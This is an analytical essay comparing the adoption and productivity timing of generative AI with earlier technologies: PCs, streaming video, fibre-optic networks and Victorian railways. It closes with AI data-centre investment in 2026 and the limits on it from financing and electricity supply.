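| Workers who used it for their job in the past week | 39.2% | Q2 2026 |
| Businesses that use AI in any function | 24% | October 2026 |
| Workers who used it for their job daily in the past week | 12% | November 2025 |
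| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 6.3% | May 2026 |
| Work hours saved | 2.2% | May 2026 |

*Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports the survey's results for May, and *Does generative AI save time at work?* (The FRED Blog) gives the figure for weekly use. The share of work hours spent using AI matters most for the economy. It averaged 6.3% across all workers, which is two and a half hours in a 40-hour week, or about five and a half hours for each person who uses AI at work. In August the share fell to 5.3%.

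Even that may be too high, because people estimate their own hours. Exame's *Quanto do seu dia já passa por IA?* (2026) compares the survey with logs from ActivTrak, whose software monitors office computers. In 443 million logged hours at 1,111 organisations, 57% of AI users spent less than 1% of their time in AI tools, or under 24 minutes a week. ActivTrak's customers are not a cross-section of the economy, and the two methods probably count different things. Someone who spends two hours on a report with a chatbot's help may report both hours, while the software records only the minutes with the chatbot on screen.

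The record has no comparable figures on hours for 1993. A clerk or accountant who used a computer at work that year may well have used it for most of the day. If so, AI's 45% represents far fewer hours of use than the PC's 46%, and AI has not yet matched the PC in the way that matters for productivity.

Surveys of firms differ even more, mostly because of how they calculate adoption and word their questions. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note published by the Federal Reserve, compares the Census Bureau's survey of businesses with the Atlanta Fed's survey of executives. At the end of 2025, the Census survey found that 18% of firms had adopted AI, while the Atlanta survey found that 78% of workers were at firms that had adopted it. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workforce. If all of these firms and no others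 used AI, the Census method would give about 1% and the Atlanta method 56%.

The wording problem is specific to the Census survey. From September 2023 it asked whether a business had used AI in the past two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 the Bureau changed this to use in any business function. Esposito and Zhang give the results:

- **Old question:** 3.7% of businesses in September 2023, 10% in October 2025.
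- **New question:** 17% in November 2025, 24% in October 2026.

The rise from 10% to 17% took about a month and exceeded the growth of the previous two years, so nearly all of it must come from the new wording. In manufacturing the reported share more than doubled, presumably because many factories used AI for marketing or accounts and had correctly answered no to the old question. Joining the two series into one line would show a surge in late 2025 that did not happen.

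Esposito and Zhang observe that the 24% is close to the share of workers using computers in 1984, seven years after the first PCs. The resemblance means little because the 24% is a share of businesses, not workers.

### Signs of a plateau

Use at work fell 4.7 points in the third quarter of 2026, the largest drop in Bick, Blandin and Deming's series, and returned to its level of late 2025. About 3,500 people in each wave have jobs. With random samples of that size, chance alone would rarely move the figure by more than about 2.3 points between two waves. Weighting and the paid panel widen the true margin, but chance still does not easily explain the drop. A seasonal pattern does not easily explain it either, because use rose in the third quarter of 2025.

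Hours of AI use fell by about a sixth, and the number of users by about a tenth. If the only change had been that people who barely used AI stopped reporting it, hours would have fallen by less than the number of users. Reported time savings hardly changed, from 2.2% of work hours to 2.1%. One unusual survey wave could produce this pattern, and so could a real decline in use. The economists' September summary for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, still described adoption as climbing, but its data ended in May.

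Other surveys are split. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated in November 2026, tracks three surveys of use at work, one of which, by Hartley and colleagues, shows a decrease. It also reports that executives in most of the countries surveyed expect their firms' use of generative AI to decline, with American, British and German firms in the lead. Executives may know little about what their staff do, but an expected decline is surprising if adoption is only halfway up an S-curve.

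Polls by Gallup suggest that the number of users has levelled off while existing users are using AI more. The Independent's *How Americans are using AI at work* reported that the share of workers using AI at least a few times a year rose from 21% in 2023 to nearly half in late 2025. According to TechRadar's *Is AI adoption at work flatlining?*, the number of users was flat in the fourth quarter of 2025, when 49% of workers said they never used AI in their job. Two quarters later, Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) put the share of users at 52%, barely higher. Daily use meanwhile rose from 12% to 15%, then to 16% in August 2026, the same month that the other survey showed a fall.

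Computers and the internet are useful precedents because growth in their use at work slowed well before everyone used them. The share of workers using computers took nine years to climb from 25% to 46% and another ten to reach 56%. Many jobs had little use for a computer at the time, and Bick and colleagues find AI use lowest in similar kinds of work, such as personal services and manual tasks. If AI use also levels off at between 50% and 60% of workers, most of the growth in the number of workers using it has already happened.

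The hours people spend using AI could still grow a lot. Bick and colleagues call current use "widespread but shallow". Adoption is above 20% in four in five occupations, but above 70% in only one in six and in no single task. People doing almost identical work differ a great deal in whether they use AI. In the survey, experienced users apply it to more of their tasks, which suggests that people learn it for one purpose and then try it on others.

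### Solow's paradox and the gain of 1995

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Roughly a third of American workers used a computer at the time. Generative AI had reached the same share of workers by early 2025, and economists, including Apollo's, have since made the same observation about it.

The productivity gain from computers came around 1995, about eight years after Solow's remark, 14 years after the IBM PC and 18 years after the first mass-market PCs. Growth in output per hour in American business roughly doubled, from about 1.5% a year to nearly 3%, then fell back after about 2004.

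There are two ways to carry this lag over to AI:

- **Keep the number of years.** Eighteen years from GPT-2 is 2037, and fourteen from ChatGPT is late 2036.
- **Shorten the lag in proportion to adoption.** AI reached 45% of workers 2.2 times as fast as the PC on the GPT-2 clock, and 18 years divided by 2.2 is about eight, which gives 2027. On the ChatGPT clock AI was 3.4 times as fast, and 14 years divided by 3.4 is about four, which also gives 2027.

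The choice of start date matters a lot when comparing speeds, but it hardly affects either answer. The ten-year gap between the answers depends on whether a technology that spreads faster also produces benefits faster.

Faster adoption would shorten the lag if the computer's productivity gain had depended on enough people having one. Much of the history suggests otherwise. Firms spent the 1980s and early 1990s redesigning work around computers, as factories had around motors, and having many users does not by itself shorten that process. The productivity surge also coincided with the arrival of the commercial internet, which made the computers that firms already owned more useful, and some of it took place in the industry that made computers and chips. A forecaster therefore can't be sure that the 14 or 18 years measure the PC's own lag rather than the wait for something else.

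Countries with access to the same machines also got very different results. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that between 1995 and 2025 output per hour grew by 88% in the United States (about 2.1% a year) and by 30% in the euro area (about 0.9% a year). Earlier research links the gap to American firms investing more in computers and software and using them better. The United States now leads in AI as well, with 43% of workers using it in early 2026, compared with 36.3% in Britain and 25.6% in Italy. Forecasters who base AI's timing on the American lag between computers and productivity gains are therefore making the optimistic choice, and those forecasting for Italy have no comparable date to use yet.

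The St. Louis Fed's economists also see a possible early sign of a productivity gain. Between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, American industries in which AI use was 10 points higher had 2.9 points more productivity growth than their earlier trends would predict. Applied to the 43% of workers who use AI, that relationship would mean about 12.5% more output per hour, roughly six times the time savings workers report. Either firms are gaining far more than their workers notice, or most of the relationship comes from something other than AI. The economists say the estimate is not causal, because AI may have spread fastest in industries that were already improving.

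## Streaming video

Streaming means playing a video while it is still arriving over a network. Most Americans who went online at home in the 1990s used telephone lines far too slow for this, so the web spread for years without home users streaming films. Time Warner demonstrated streamed films in 1994, Netflix began selling a streaming service in 2007, and by about 2012 streaming brought in most of Netflix's revenue. People therefore often use streaming as an example of a technology that spread quickly once one missing part became available.

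### The Orlando trial

Time Warner, then the world's largest media company, announced its Full Service Network in January 1993. Subscribers in the suburbs of Orlando, Florida, would order films, shop, bank and play games through their televisions. The company planned to open the network to 4,000 homes in April 1994. A month before, it postponed the opening because the software and set-top boxes were proving harder to build than expected (*Time Warner Delays Information Superhighway Test*, Los Angeles Times, 1994).

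The launch took place in a hotel ballroom on 14 December 1994. Next TV's *Orlando Revisited* describes how the chief executive ordered a film, skipped forward and paused it, then ordered a second film and found the first still where he had left it. Leddy's *FSN* adds that the network had kept crashing the night before. Engineers had a backup demonstration ready on laserdisc, but they didn't need it.

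This was little more than a demonstration of capability. The network served six homes at first, according to *Time Warner delivers full-service video network* (Kotelly, 1995). It reached 62 by June 1995 and the full 4,000 only around the middle of 1996, according to *Deconstructing Interactive TV Networks* (Kim, 1999). A rival trial by the telephone company Bell Atlantic reached 1,000 homes in Fairfax County, Virginia, in 1995. Both companies gave up in 1997.

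Cost was the main reason Time Warner closed the Orlando trial. Each home needed a $4,500 terminal that combined a cable box with a computer workstation. A household paying $4 a film would have had to order more than 1,100 films to cover the terminal alone. Press reports quoting anonymous sources put the cost of the whole project at $300 million to $500 million, or $75,000 to $125,000 per home. The terminals account for only about $18 million of that, so most of the money was probably spent on development that later systems would not have to repeat.

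There is little evidence that weak demand caused the failure, though Kim's survey of explanations also lists it. The developers say most of the paid services found an audience, but they have an interest in saying so. Next TV's *FSN's Digital Legacy, 10 Years Later* provides better evidence of demand. It reports that a decade after the launch, Time Warner Cable had over 1.4 million subscription video-on-demand customers, and that its average on-demand customer used the service 24 times a month. By then the company had developed a much cheaper box.

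### Posting DVDs while waiting

In the 1990s, the web was too slow to replace Time Warner's private network. In *On-ramp Prospects for the Information Superhighway Dream*, Bell and Gemmell (1996) found that homes typically connected at less than 28.8 kilobits per second (kbit/s). Low-quality video needed 1.5 megabits per second (Mbit/s), over fifty times as much, and television quality needed 4 to 6 Mbit/s. They placed the bottleneck in the "last mile" of wire between the home and the network. Long-distance fibre, which companies kept laying until 2001, was already fast. As a result, early web video came with slow downloads, crashes and long pauses while the next few seconds loaded.

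Reed Hastings and Marc Randolph founded Netflix in 1997 expecting to deliver films over the internet eventually. In Product Habits' *How Netflix Became a $100 Billion Company in 20 Years*, Randolph recalls that presenting the company as a download or streaming business then would have been disastrous. They rented out DVDs by mail instead. Discs were light enough to send cheaply, and American law let anyone who bought one rent it out without the studio's permission.

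Netflix's DVD business was also a bet on an immature technology, but the wait was much shorter. According to the business-school case *Netflix*, the share of American households with a DVD player rose from 5% in 1999 to 13% in 2000, and 37% of households with a television had one by 2002. By early 2007, Netflix had 6.6 million subscribers. It had spent $10 million on internet video in 2006, about 1% of that year's revenue of nearly $1 billion, so it could afford to be wrong about when internet video would take off.

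Netflix tested internet delivery as early as 2001. One film took 16 hours to download and cost $10 in bandwidth charges, according to Startup Savant's *Reed Hastings Created the Netflix Revolution With a Culture Like No Other*. Other companies sold films online before Netflix did. By early 2007 Movielink, a joint venture of several studios, offered about 1,500 films, and its rival CinemaNow offered a few thousand.

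Netflix's streaming service opened in January 2007 with about 1,000 titles, compared with more than 70,000 on DVD. It came free with a DVD subscription and worked only in Internet Explorer on a Windows computer. EE World's *Memory lane an instant hit* reports 5 million streams by July, fewer than one per subscriber, and 10 million a month later.

Streaming grew once subscribers had more to watch and could watch it on a television. Netflix had about 6 million subscribers when streaming began and 23 million at the end of 2011, despite losing about 800,000 that year after it started charging separately for DVDs and streaming. It had more than 44 million by the end of 2013, including many outside the United States.

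### What had to arrive

Home broadband is only one of the parts that streaming needed.

| Part | Position before | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Home broadband | About 3% of American adults in June 2000 | 33% in May 2005, 47% in early 2007, 63% in 2009 |
| Compression | Television quality needed 4–6 Mbit/s in 1996 | The H.264 standard of 2003 needed roughly half as many bits |
| Delivery networks | Many viewers drew on one distant server | Akamai, founded in 1998, and its rivals kept copies close to viewers |
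| Licences | Studios kept most new films off the internet | Netflix licensed some 2,500 titles through the cable channel Starz in 2008 |
| Connected televisions | Films played on a computer screen | Roku's Netflix box and the Xbox 360 put them on televisions in 2008 |

The first two broadband figures come from Horrigan (2005), *Broadband Adoption in the United States*, and the last two from later surveys by his employer, the Pew Research Center. Cable companies began selling fast connections widely in about 1995 and telephone companies in about 1997. Broadband reached a tenth of the population around 2001, about as quickly as the personal computer had. Horrigan (2005) predicted that growth would slow, because most heavy internet users had already switched and the remaining dial-up users were older, poorer and less interested. But broadband's share rose slightly faster over the next four years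 than it had over the previous five, another case of a forecaster expecting growth to slow too soon.

People switched to broadband for email and the ordinary web, not to watch films. Horrigan describes an earlier worry that nobody would pay for broadband until there was good content, and that nobody would make the content until there were subscribers. Netflix could then use a network that its customers had already paid for, whereas Time Warner had tried to build the network, the boxes and the service together.

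Licences were harder to get. In 2004 Hastings explained in the Los Angeles Times' *On a Mission to Change the Economics of Hollywood* that a studio received about $15 from each DVD sold and about $2 from a rental or download, so it had good reason to hold its films back from the internet. The *Netflix* case ranks the shortage of films as a bigger limit on online video in January 2007 than the lack of a link between computer and television, and faster internet would have fixed neither problem.

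When a technology needs several parts, its date is set by the last one to arrive:

launch date = max(date of part 1, date of part 2, …, date of part n)

Suppose each of the five parts independently had an even chance of being ready by 2007. The chance that all five were ready would be one in 32, or about 3%. The parts weren't actually independent, since more broadband homes made licences more valuable and connected televisions easier to sell. Even so, a forecaster who follows one bottleneck and assumes the rest will be ready will usually predict too early a date.

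### The timing calculation

Of the parts that make up streaming video, connection speed has the best-known trend. In 1998 the web-design consultant Jakob Nielsen proposed that a heavy user's connection speed grows by 50% a year. CircleID's *Nielsen's Law of Internet Bandwidth* explains that he based this on his own connections, starting with a 300 bit/s modem in 1984. He measured growth of 53% a year up to 1998, which he rounded to 50%, and 49% a year over the following decade.

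The time needed to reach a given speed is

years = ln(speed needed / speed now) / ln(1 + growth rate)

where ln is the natural logarithm. From a 56 kbit/s modem in 1998, a heavy user reaches 1.5 Mbit/s after 8.1 years, in early 2006, and 3 Mbit/s after 9.8 years, in late 2007. Netflix began streaming between those two dates.

The match looks better than it is, because modest changes to the assumptions move the dates by years.

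| Assumptions | 1.5 Mbit/s | 3 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| 56 kbit/s in 1998, growing 50% a year | 2006 | 2007 |
| 128 kbit/s in 1998, growing 50% a year | 2004 | 2005 |
| 56 kbit/s in 1998, growing 60% a year | 2005 | 2006 |
| 56 kbit/s in 1998, growing 20% a year | 2016 | 2019 |

The second row is a reasonable alternative because Nielsen had a faster digital telephone line in 1998, a type that could reach 128 kbit/s. The third row follows *Keeping Pace with Nielsen’s Law* (Knittle, 2016), which suggests that the top speeds on sale may have grown by closer to 60% a year.

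The fourth row shows what could happen to people who are not heavy users. Advanced Television's *Broadband improvements show 'Neilsen's Law'* reports that demand per broadband home in Europe grew by almost 20% a year over five years. That figure measures bandwidth used, not the speed people could buy, so the row is only an illustration. But a mass-market service needs ordinary customers, and in May 2005, when a heavy user had almost enough speed, two-thirds of American adults had no broadband at home.

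The larger problem is the choice of 1.5 to 3 Mbit/s, which looks obvious only in hindsight. A forecaster in 1998 who wanted television quality would have used Bell and Gemmell's 4 to 6 Mbit/s, which gives a forecast of 2008 to 2009. Better compression then lowered the speed needed for a given picture, and Netflix found that people would accept a picture worse than a DVD's if it started at once. Short clips needed even less speed because they didn't have to look good or play for two hours, so YouTube could open in 2005, two years before Netflix began streaming.

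Compression has kept reducing the connection speed that video needs. Telecompetitor's *Bandwidth Demand Forecast* describes a study in which the research firm Strategy Analytics argues that better encoding tends to cancel out the extra bandwidth needed for sharper screens. The firm expected annual growth in demand for download bandwidth to fall from 34% in 2018 to 6% in 2030.

The cost of posting a disc would have made a better threshold, because Netflix knew it in advance. In a talk in about 2010, reported in UC Santa Cruz's *Netflix CEO*, Hastings put the postal cost at about $1 per DVD rental and the cost of streaming a film at under five cents. Bandwidth for one film had cost $10 in 2001. If that cost fell by the same percentage each year, it dropped below the cost of postage in about 2005. A forecaster in 2001 would still have had to guess the rate of decline, but not the threshold.

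### How the forecasts turned out

Hastings made dated forecasts about streaming for some seventeen years, and others made some before him.

| Made in | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Bell Atlantic's chief executive: within five years, viewers will watch programmes when they choose | Bell Atlantic's own service closed in 1997 |
| 1996 | Bell and Gemmell: even low-quality video is unlikely to reach homes before 2001 | About right |
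| 1997 | Netflix's founders: half the business will be over the internet within five years | None in 2002, over half by 2012 |
| 2001 | Hastings: Netflix will stop posting DVDs in about 2007 | It stopped in 2023 |
| 2004 | Hastings: Netflix will offer downloads in 2005 | It offered streaming in January 2007 |
| 2009 | Hastings: streaming will be half of revenue by 2013 | About 79% |
| 2014 | Hastings: half of all television will come over the internet by 2016 | Streaming had 26% of viewing in May 2021 and 44.8% in May 2025 |

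The 1997 forecast was as much a target as a prediction, and the evidence for the 2001 one is the technology columnist Robert Cringely's recollection of a conversation ten years earlier, in *Net Flixup* (2011). In both, Hastings named the right technology but expected it far too soon. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that this is the usual pattern in technology forecasts, including those of MIT's Media Lab.

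Hastings underestimated streaming in 2009, even though he had two years of data on how subscribers used it. Startup Savant gives streaming's share of Netflix's revenue in 2013 as 80%, which is close to the 79% in Netflix's annual report (about $3.46 billion of $4.37 billion). The share had already reached 68% in 2012. Hastings also had some control over the result. Streaming came free with DVDs in 2009 and had no revenue of its own until Netflix priced the two separately, and Netflix decided when to do that and what to charge.

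Hastings had no such control over television as a whole. Fortune reported his 2014 forecast from a profile in The New Yorker. The shares in the table come from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, which is unrelated to Nielsen's law. Streaming first exceeded broadcast and cable combined in May 2025. Nielsen counts a broadcast or cable channel watched through an internet service as broadcast or cable, so the share arriving over the internet was somewhat higher than 44.8%. Even so, Hastings was several years too early, because streaming had only about a quarter of viewing five years after his deadline.

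Streaming therefore fits the pattern of fast growth after a bottleneck disappears, but only on some measures. Netflix launched its streaming service twelve years after the Orlando demonstration, and streaming took about five more years to supply most of the company's revenue. Eighteen years after the launch, streaming still had less than half of television viewing by Nielsen's count. A household could subscribe to Netflix in a few minutes and still watch cable for most of the evening. Surveys of AI at work show a similar gap between the share of workers who use AI and the share of working hours in which they use it.

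The technologist Nathan Myhrvold was more cautious about the date. In January 2000 he told Wired that within three decades there would be no television as such, only video over the internet, as different from the television of 2000 as MTV was from 1950s variety shows. Karpf, in *From the WIRED archives*, says Myhrvold was right about the technology but misjudged the business. By 2023 streaming companies were adding advertisements, sharing content and starting to resemble the cable companies they had displaced.

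### The same calculation for AI

Some forecasts of AI combine a trend and a threshold in the same way. The forecaster estimates how much computing power human-level AI requires, extends the trend in computing power, and finds the year when the trend reaches that amount.

In his 1998 article *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer would need about a billion instructions a second to match the image processing in the human retina. The brain is roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10^14 instructions a second. He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s.

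Moravec was about right on the hardware. Nvidia's top consumer graphics card of 2025 had a list price of about $2,000 and does roughly 10^14 calculations a second, although these calculations are not quite the same unit as his instructions. The card alone does not give its owner a machine with a person's abilities, because Moravec's threshold covers only the computing needed to run a brain's worth of processing, and leaves out the far larger amount needed to train a system to do something useful with it.

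Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used training as the threshold in her 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Since nobody knows how much computing it takes to train such a system, she made several estimates from biological comparisons and gave each a weight. One of the lowest estimates is the processing a person's brain does while they grow up, which is 10^24 operations (10^15 a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years). The highest is all the processing done by animals' nervous systems over evolution, about 10^41 operations.

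Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford each amount of computing. She accounted for falling hardware prices, rising budgets and better algorithms, which reduce the computing needed for a given result much as compression reduced the bandwidth needed to stream a film. Her median date was around 2050.

The faster computing grows, the less a mistake in the threshold shifts the predicted date. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train the largest models has grown four- to five-fold a year. At five-fold growth, each factor of ten in the threshold moves the date by ln 10 / ln 5 = 1.4 years. At 50% a year, the growth rate in Nielsen's law, it would move the date by 5.7 years.

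An error of a given size in the threshold therefore matters less for AI than it did for streaming, but forecasters know the AI threshold far less precisely. Estimates of the speed needed for video ranged from 1.5 to 6 Mbit/s, a factor of four, or 3.4 years of growth under Nielsen's law. Cotra's range of 10^24 to 10^41 spans 17 orders of magnitude, or 24 years at five-fold annual growth.

Five-fold growth is also unlikely to last that long. Much of it comes from companies spending more on each model, and a budget cannot keep multiplying for decades. If spending levelled off and cheaper hardware alone sustained growth of, say, 40% a year, each factor of ten would take 6.8 years and all 17 would take 116. The forecast therefore depends heavily on when spending stops rising, and Nielsen's law has no equivalent turning point.

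A median of 2050 can't be scored yet in 2026, but some of its inputs can be checked. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, roughly twenty times the amount for one human childhood. Nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. This counts against the lowest compute thresholds, to which Cotra had given little weight, but doesn't rule out the higher ones.

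Faster progress in algorithms suggests an earlier date. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, but Epoch AI has since estimated a halving about every eight months for language models. If computing also grows five-fold a year, the two together produce a ten-fold gain in about 0.9 years, compared with 1.4 years from growth in computing alone. In 2022, Cotra moved her median estimate to 2040.

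Her forecast is for when someone could afford to train such a system, and people and firms would then take more time to adopt it. In the streaming calculation, heavy users had fast enough connections by about 2007, but television viewers were still switching to streaming in 2025.

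## Fibre-optic networks and railways

Cotra's forecast depends on how long companies keep spending more on each new model, and a financial crash could make them stop. American telecoms companies laid optical fibre far ahead of demand in the late 1990s, as British railway companies did with track in the 1840s. Investors lost heavily in both booms, but use of the networks kept growing.

### The 100-day claim

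The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened local telephone service to competition just as the web was becoming popular. In *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) write that the boom that followed began in 1997 and the bust in 2000. A widely quoted estimate puts American telecoms investment in the five years after the Act at more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed. That is a little over 1% of national output a year.

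Much of the case for building fibre networks rested on the claim that internet traffic doubled every three or four months, often given as 100 days. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In May 2000 Mike O'Dell of WorldCom, whose UUNET subsidiary ran the world's largest internet backbone, was still presenting the 100-day figure.

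In *Growth of the Internet* (2001), Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko of AT&T Labs compared the claim with actual traffic. They had precise counts for 1990 to 1994 from the main American backbone of the time, but had to estimate traffic for later years because nobody collected complete data. The middle column below shows their results. The last column shows what traffic would have been if it had doubled every 100 days from the end of 1996.

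| December | Traffic on US backbones (terabytes a month) | With a doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1994 | 16.3 | |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

The formula behind the last column is

growth factor = 2^(days elapsed / doubling time in days)

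Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in one year and about 2,000-fold in three. Doubling every year gives only 8-fold growth in three years, so a company that planned on the faster rate would have built about 250 times too much capacity. Coffman and Odlyzko use "doubling" loosely, for anything from 70% to 150% growth a year, but even 150% gives only a 16-fold increase in three years.

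The claim was true in 1995 and 1996, when the public discovered the web and traffic grew about 90-fold over the two years. Growth then returned to the yearly doubling of the early 1990s. People who kept quoting the faster rate could have found their mistake with simple arithmetic. Coffman and Odlyzko calculate that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994, each of America's 150 million internet users would have been receiving about 5 Mbit/s around the clock by the end of 2000, about 90 times what a dial-up modem could carry.

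Users did not always fill new capacity at once, though people at the time also believed they would. Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled its link to the United States in May 1998 and reported brisk use in a press release, with afternoon traffic above 80 of the available 90 Mbit/s. Coffman and Odlyzko checked the daily logs and found that traffic had risen by less than a third, and that average weekday use had fallen from just under 60% of capacity to about 35%.

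### Five times the fibre, five hundred times the capacity

Builders made a second mistake when they applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole long-distance network. At the end of 1997 the internet took up only about 10% of that network's bandwidth. Voice calls took up 45% and were growing by 10% a year, and private data lines took up another 45% and were growing by 40%. With the internet doubling yearly, total demand after four years comes to

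0.45 × 1.1^4 + 0.45 × 1.4^4 + 0.10 × 2^4 ≈ 4 times its starting level

Over the same four years, companies increased the miles of fibre about fivefold. New equipment could also send many colours of light down one fibre, each carrying its own data, which raised a fibre's capacity about a hundredfold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, mostly because of better equipment. If the 100-day claim had been true, demand would have grown about 2,500-fold, so anyone who believed it could have thought companies were building cautiously.

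The share of fibre left unused depends on what one counts. The most quoted figure, 95%, appeared in a June 2001 Deseret News headline, *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines*. Channel Futures (2001) reported an estimate by the research firm TeleChoice that 80% of US fibre was dark, meaning it carried no light. According to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, the research firm TeleGeography estimated that carriers had lit about 1% of the cables' potential capacity, because only 10% of the fibres carried traffic and only 10% of the channels in those fibres were lit.

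Some of this spare capacity was sensible. Digging is the expensive part, so a company that opens a trench lays more fibre than it needs and adds the electronics later. Lightwave's *Is too much fiber not enough?* relays an objection from the fibre maker OFS Fitel to another gloomy figure, Merrill Lynch's finding that carriers used only 3% of their active capacity in 2001. The 3% is an average, and networks need enough capacity for busier hours. OFS Fitel had fibre to sell, and although its point is fair, it doesn't come close to explaining a gap of this size. Prices also fell, as they would in a glut. Deseret News reports that the price of a ten-year contract for a line carrying nearly 600 conversations dropped from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million two years later.

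Much of the fibre also stopped short of customers. The Seattle Times' *Fiber-optic lines languish under scarred city streets* (2002) describes unused cable lying within yards of homes and offices because companies that had spent $1 million or more a mile on their networks could not afford to connect the buildings.

### Who went bankrupt and who used the fibre

The telecoms industry had more than 60 bankruptcies by 2002, according to Communications of the ACM. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy that July. Noam (2006) puts the industry's accumulated debt at over $1 trillion worldwide and the fall in its share values at $4 trillion. Capital investment halved, and the industry did not stabilise until 2004.

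Internet traffic kept growing throughout, but the glut outlasted some forecasts. TeleChoice suggested in 2001 that demand could use up the dark fibre between the twelve largest American cities by 2004. That September, Wired (2004) reported that prices on routes between American cities had fallen 55% in twelve months, even though global internet traffic had more than doubled.

A rough calculation makes the long wait less surprising. Even if the networks had been full at the end of 1997, 500-fold growth in capacity and fourfold growth in demand would have left capacity at 125 times demand at the end of 2001. If demand doubled every year, it would take seven years to catch up, until late 2008. The real date varied by route, and Communications of the ACM reports that companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of the decade and that much of the old fibre was still dark when the decade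 ended.

*Seeing Double* (O'Trakoun, 2025) concludes that demand eventually caught up and the investment was not wasted. Surviving carriers, and later internet companies such as Google, bought or leased dark fibre cheaply, and home broadband and services such as Netflix filled it. Coffman and Odlyzko measured traffic better than almost anyone, but they thought streaming media was unlikely to dominate it, and video later became the largest part. Their estimate of traffic growth was accurate enough to show that there was too much fibre, even though they did not know what people would eventually use it for.

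### British railways in the 1840s

The railway boom was much larger for its time. Odlyzko estimates that Britain's spending on railways over about five years, scaled to the size of the American economy when he was writing, was equivalent to $4 trillion to $5 trillion. If that economy produced about $15 trillion a year, as it did in the early 2010s, the total was roughly 30% of one year's output, or an average of 6% a year. At the peak in 1847, about twice as many men were building railways as were serving in the British Army.

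Promoters told investors that new lines would cost about £20,000 a mile to build and earn £2,000 a mile each year. *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) shows that construction usually cost 50 to 100% more than they claimed, and that most new lines earned £1,000 to £1,500 a mile. The table below gives Odlyzko's figures for the industry, with total revenue calculated from the other two columns.

| Year | Miles open | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
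|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1851 | 6,890 | £2,220 | £15.3 million |

An index of railway shares fell 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. Charlotte Brontë, who lost heavily, wrote that the railways had deprived very many people "almost of their daily bread". Over the same period, the railways' total revenue rose by 43%. They kept attracting passengers and freight, but revenue grew too slowly for the capital spent. At Odlyzko's costs per mile, the industry spent about £153 million on the lines it added between 1845 and 1851, and its yearly revenue rose by £6.5 million, a return of about 4% before paying for coal, staff or repairs.

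The warning signs were public here too. Odlyzko (2010) argues in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that trustworthy figures available at the time showed there would not be enough demand.

Harford (2025), in *Are bubbles good, actually?*, suggested to Odlyzko and to the historians William Quinn and John Turner that the boom was worth it because Britain got its railways, but they were less positive. Many of the lines served the country for generations, but planners could have designed the network more efficiently, and building fewer miles more slowly might have brought most of the benefit. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, finds that an earlier British railway mania, in the 1830s, made money for its investors even though it was also huge and wildly speculative. A forecaster who considers only the 1840s and the 1990s, two booms that ended badly, would miss this more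 successful case.

### AI data centres in 2026

Four companies account for much of the spending on AI data centres. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks how many billions of dollars each expects to invest in 2026.

| Company | Forecast in January | Forecast in July | Forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
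| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The total is a little over 2% of American output, about twice the telecoms boom's share and well under half the railways'. It overstates these companies' spending on AI in America, since they also build abroad and about a third of Amazon's investment in the third quarter went outside its cloud business. But it leaves out spending by other companies. For 2027, LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of $1.16 trillion for the largest cloud companies.

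Until recently, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft paid for data centres out of profits. In the first nine months of 2025, they had $144 billion of operating cash left after capital spending. In the same period of 2026, they had $1.3 billion left out of $498 billion, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on the Turkish finance site Hisse.net. In the third quarter, every company except Microsoft spent more than it took in.

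The companies are borrowing to fill the gap. LaC News24 counts $218 billion of bonds issued in those nine months by the four and the software company Oracle. Some borrowing doesn't appear directly on a technology company's books. Meta, for example, owns 20% of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029. Smaller firms that rent out AI computing are in a weaker position. According to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, the yield on bonds of one of them, CoreWeave, reached almost 18% in late November, which means lenders saw a serious chance of default.

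Money isn't the only limit on building:

- **Power.** Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) lists a shortage of electricity, along with dearer borrowing, as a reason why construction has become slower and more expensive. Sterling (2026), in *Bubble or Boom?*, describes AI hardware sitting in warehouses until there is electricity to run it.
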